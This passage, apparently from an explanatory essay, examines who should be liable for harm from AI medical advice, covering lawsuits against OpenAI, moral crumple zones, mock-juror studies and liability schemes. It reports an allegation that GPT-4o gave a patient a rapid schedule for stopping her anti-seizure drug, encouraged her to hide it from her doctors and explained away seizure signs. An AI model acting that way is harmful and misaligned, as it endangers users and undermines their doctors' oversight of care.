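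His point seems right for a tool that gives a named diagnosis and a plan for living with it. OpenAI's usage policies bar people from using ChatGPT for medical advice without a licensed professional, according to ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*. Yet the company has said that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health and wellness questions every week, so it would struggle to argue that it could not foresee such use.

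Winters also wants the court to make OpenAI suspend its consumer health products until independent auditors find them safe, and build in refusals to diagnose or recommend treatment. The company launched Health in ChatGPT a day after the suit (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit*, 2026). An audit would address the failure he describes more precisely than a ban on diagnosis, which would also block correct warnings. Nobody has reported a ruling on his claims.

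The second suit is about treatment. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after stopping lamotrigine, which controlled her seizures. Her parents sued OpenAI on 27 October, alleging that GPT-4o gave her a schedule for cutting her daily dose from 400 milligrams to zero in about 25 days and encouraged her to hide this from her doctors. Her neurologist said he would not have considered such a reduction, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*.

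Part of the Wan case concerns how the chatbot interpreted symptoms. As her dose fell, Wan described confusion and lost time, and the chatbot allegedly attributed possible signs of seizures to other causes. Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death* (2026) reports that in their last exchange it told her a headache was part of her brain's recovery.

The family's lawyers argue that OpenAI could have made prescription advice as off-limits as reproducing copyrighted text, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. The company's published rules for its models don't let users override the copyright refusal, but give less force to the limits on medical advice. The comparison is meant to show that a safer design was available. The argument is stronger for a schedule to stop a drug than for diagnosis,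 where a refusal can itself be dangerous.

OpenAI called the death "incredibly heartbreaking" and said that it had since withdrawn GPT-4o and that newer models are better at recognising when someone needs urgent help. Those changes don't settle whether GPT-4o was defective when Wan used it. OpenAI had not answered in court when IBTimes UK reported the case. The suit joins a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco over GPT-4o, which began with 12 cases in February 2026. Those cases mostly concern psychological harm, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The first rulings may therefore come from cases with little to do with medicine.

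Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, brought the third suit on 14 October 2026 under the state's Consumer Fraud Act, accusing OpenAI of misleading parents about ChatGPT's safety. Seven other states sued separately. Dangerous medical advice is one of several allegations, and the example in HPPR's *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts* (2026) is a teenager who died after combining drugs, not a missed diagnosis. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them, according to Arab News' *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children*. The states have not proved their allegations in court.

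In a consumer protection suit, the state concentrates on what the company told the public. Unlike a patient suing for harm, it generally does not have to show that a particular answer caused a particular patient's injury. The state can win penalties and changes to the product, but a patient with an embolism would still normally need to bring her own case.

OpenAI's arguments in other cases suggest how it may defend claims over medical advice. In October 2026 it told a Florida court that ChatGPT can't be considered a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In November it argued that it should not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about violent threats (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). Both cases concern mass shootings, and each argument is reasonable on its own. But if courts accepted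 similar arguments about medical advice, OpenAI would have neither a manufacturer's strict liability nor a professional's duties.

SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains that product liability has traditionally covered tangible products, not services. If a court decides that a chatbot isn't a product, patients could still sue for ordinary negligence. That claim may extend to the chatbot's design, since in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features.

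### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Elish, gives a reason to worry about the third arrangement. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human in a complex automated system can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for something they had only limited control over and so protecting the system and its makers.

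One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped, but a control room light led the operators to think the valve was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame nevertheless fell on the operators.

A doctor who approves an assistant's messages could be in a similar position. Her name is on the message, and negligence law gives the patient a familiar way to sue her, even though she did not choose the interview questions, write the summary that left out the flight, or set the limit of two minutes per patient. A claim against the maker requires expensive experts and relies on an unsettled legal theory of what the software is.

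The best argument for holding doctors solely answerable is that it makes them careful. A doctor who knows that she alone will answer for a message has a strong reason to read the transcript, whereas parties who share the blame may each assume that another has checked. A doctor also has more power than an operator in a control room, because she can refuse to approve a message and ask the patient to come in.

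This is a good argument for holding her to what she can do, but not for making her answer for the rest, because fear of a lawsuit can't show her a question the software left out or give her more time. Her duty can still be demanding if others share responsibility. A surgeon remains responsible for operating carefully even when the maker of a defective implant is also liable.

### How fear of blame changes what doctors do

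Experiments with mock jurors suggest which choices are legally risky for doctors. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor followed or rejected its advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged a doctor who followed the advice more favourably than one who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, a doctor who rejected the advice got no similar benefit.

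A second experiment directly tested how jurors treat a radiologist who disagrees with an AI. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) gave 1,334 people a case in which a radiologist had missed an abnormality on a scan. When it was a brain bleed, about 56% sided with the patient if the radiologist had used no AI, and 73% did if an AI had found the bleed. If the AI had missed it too, 50% sided with the patient, which was not significantly different from the result without AI. Jurors who also learned how often the AI raised false alarms were less likely to blame a radiologist who had rejected a correct alarm.

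So an AI that agrees with a doctor's mistake may give her little legal protection, while overruling an AI that turns out to be right may seriously weaken her defense. The participants read short summaries and didn't deliberate as a jury or hear opposing experts, and most real malpractice claims never reach a jury, so the percentages are a poor forecast of verdicts. But doctors act on what they expect to happen, and these results give them a reason to follow alarms they don't believe.

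Suppose an assistant warns of a possible clot in 1,000 patients and five have one. Their 0.5% risk is well below the 2% threshold in the earlier example, so most of them shouldn't have a scan unless something else raises their risk. But a doctor who scans all 1,000 is unlikely to be sued over the 995 clear results, while one who overrules a correct warning leaves a record that the patient's lawyer can use. Fear of blame can therefore lead doctors to rely too much on alarms even when their own judgement is sound.

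Liability can lead doctors to avoid useful tools or to keep poorer records. A doctor who writes down "possible clot" and then accepts the assistant's suggestion of a strain creates strong evidence against herself if the patient did have a clot. A liability rule that discourages doctors from recording their own diagnosis first would make mistakes harder to find.

### Ways to divide the liability

*Shared liability* would make each party pay for the failures it controlled. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a formula in 1947 that helps to explain why. Under it, a party is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent.

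Suppose one draft in 2,000 falsely reassures someone with a dangerous condition, the average resulting harm is $400,000, and reading the transcript prevents half of that harm. Reading it then prevents an average of $100 of harm per draft, so it is worthwhile if it takes $15 of a doctor's time. Suppose also that adding a question about travel costs the maker $50,000, or five cents for each of a million interviews, and prevents one such injury in every 20,000 interviews, a benefit of $20 per interview. Both precautions are worth taking, and holding only the doctor or only the maker liable would weaken the other's reason to act. Courts generally judge doctors by professional practice, not by comparing costs and benefits in this way, but the comparison is a useful guide to what the law should encourage.

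When liability is shared, the law still needs a rule for what happens if one party can't pay. If a court awards the woman $1 million and assigns 50% of the fault to the maker, 30% to the clinic and 20% to the doctor, she might collect only $500,000 if the maker is bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, she could collect the whole sum from the clinic, which would then bear the risk of the maker's bankruptcy. Contracts can also change who pays. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools*, advise hospitals to negotiate these terms because they can shift a developer's costs onto the hospital. A small practice has little power to refuse them.

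A narrower proposal would make the maker liable for unsupervised advice. If no doctor sees the advice before the patient acts on it, the maker is the only other party that could have made it safer. Opponents fear that companies would respond by refusing all medical questions or sending everybody to hospital. This is a serious objection to liability for every wrong answer, since even a good tool will sometimes miss a clot. The objection is weaker if the patient must show that the tool was defective, for example because it didn't ask about recent travel when someone reported a swollen calf. A maker could then reduce its liability by improving the questions its tool asks.

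A no-fault insurance fund could compensate patients without a long dispute over blame. If one interview in 100,000 led to an injury costing $500,000, a levy of $5 per interview would cover the injuries, before administrative costs. A flat levy would give makers no reason to improve their tools. Insurers could charge less for safer tools, but only if they had reliable data on harm. The fund would still need to decide which injuries the advice caused, which is often the hardest part of a lawsuit. Nobody would have to explain what went wrong unless the fund also investigated cases.

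*Protection for doctors who document their review* addresses Elish's concern most directly. If a doctor had read the transcript, recorded her own diagnosis and given a reason for accepting or rejecting the assistant's, a court could presume that she had been careful. The patient could still rebut this presumption by showing that no competent doctor would have made that decision. Doctors would then be penalized less for keeping honest records and for sensibly disagreeing with the software.

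Clinics might treat the record as a formality, as they might the disclosure exemption for reviewed messages, because a doctor can write "transcript read" without reading the transcript. The protection should therefore require evidence that the clinic gave the doctor enough time to read it and had measured how many planted errors its reviewers catch. If the clinic could not produce that evidence, it would be fairer to remove the clinic's defence than the doctor's.
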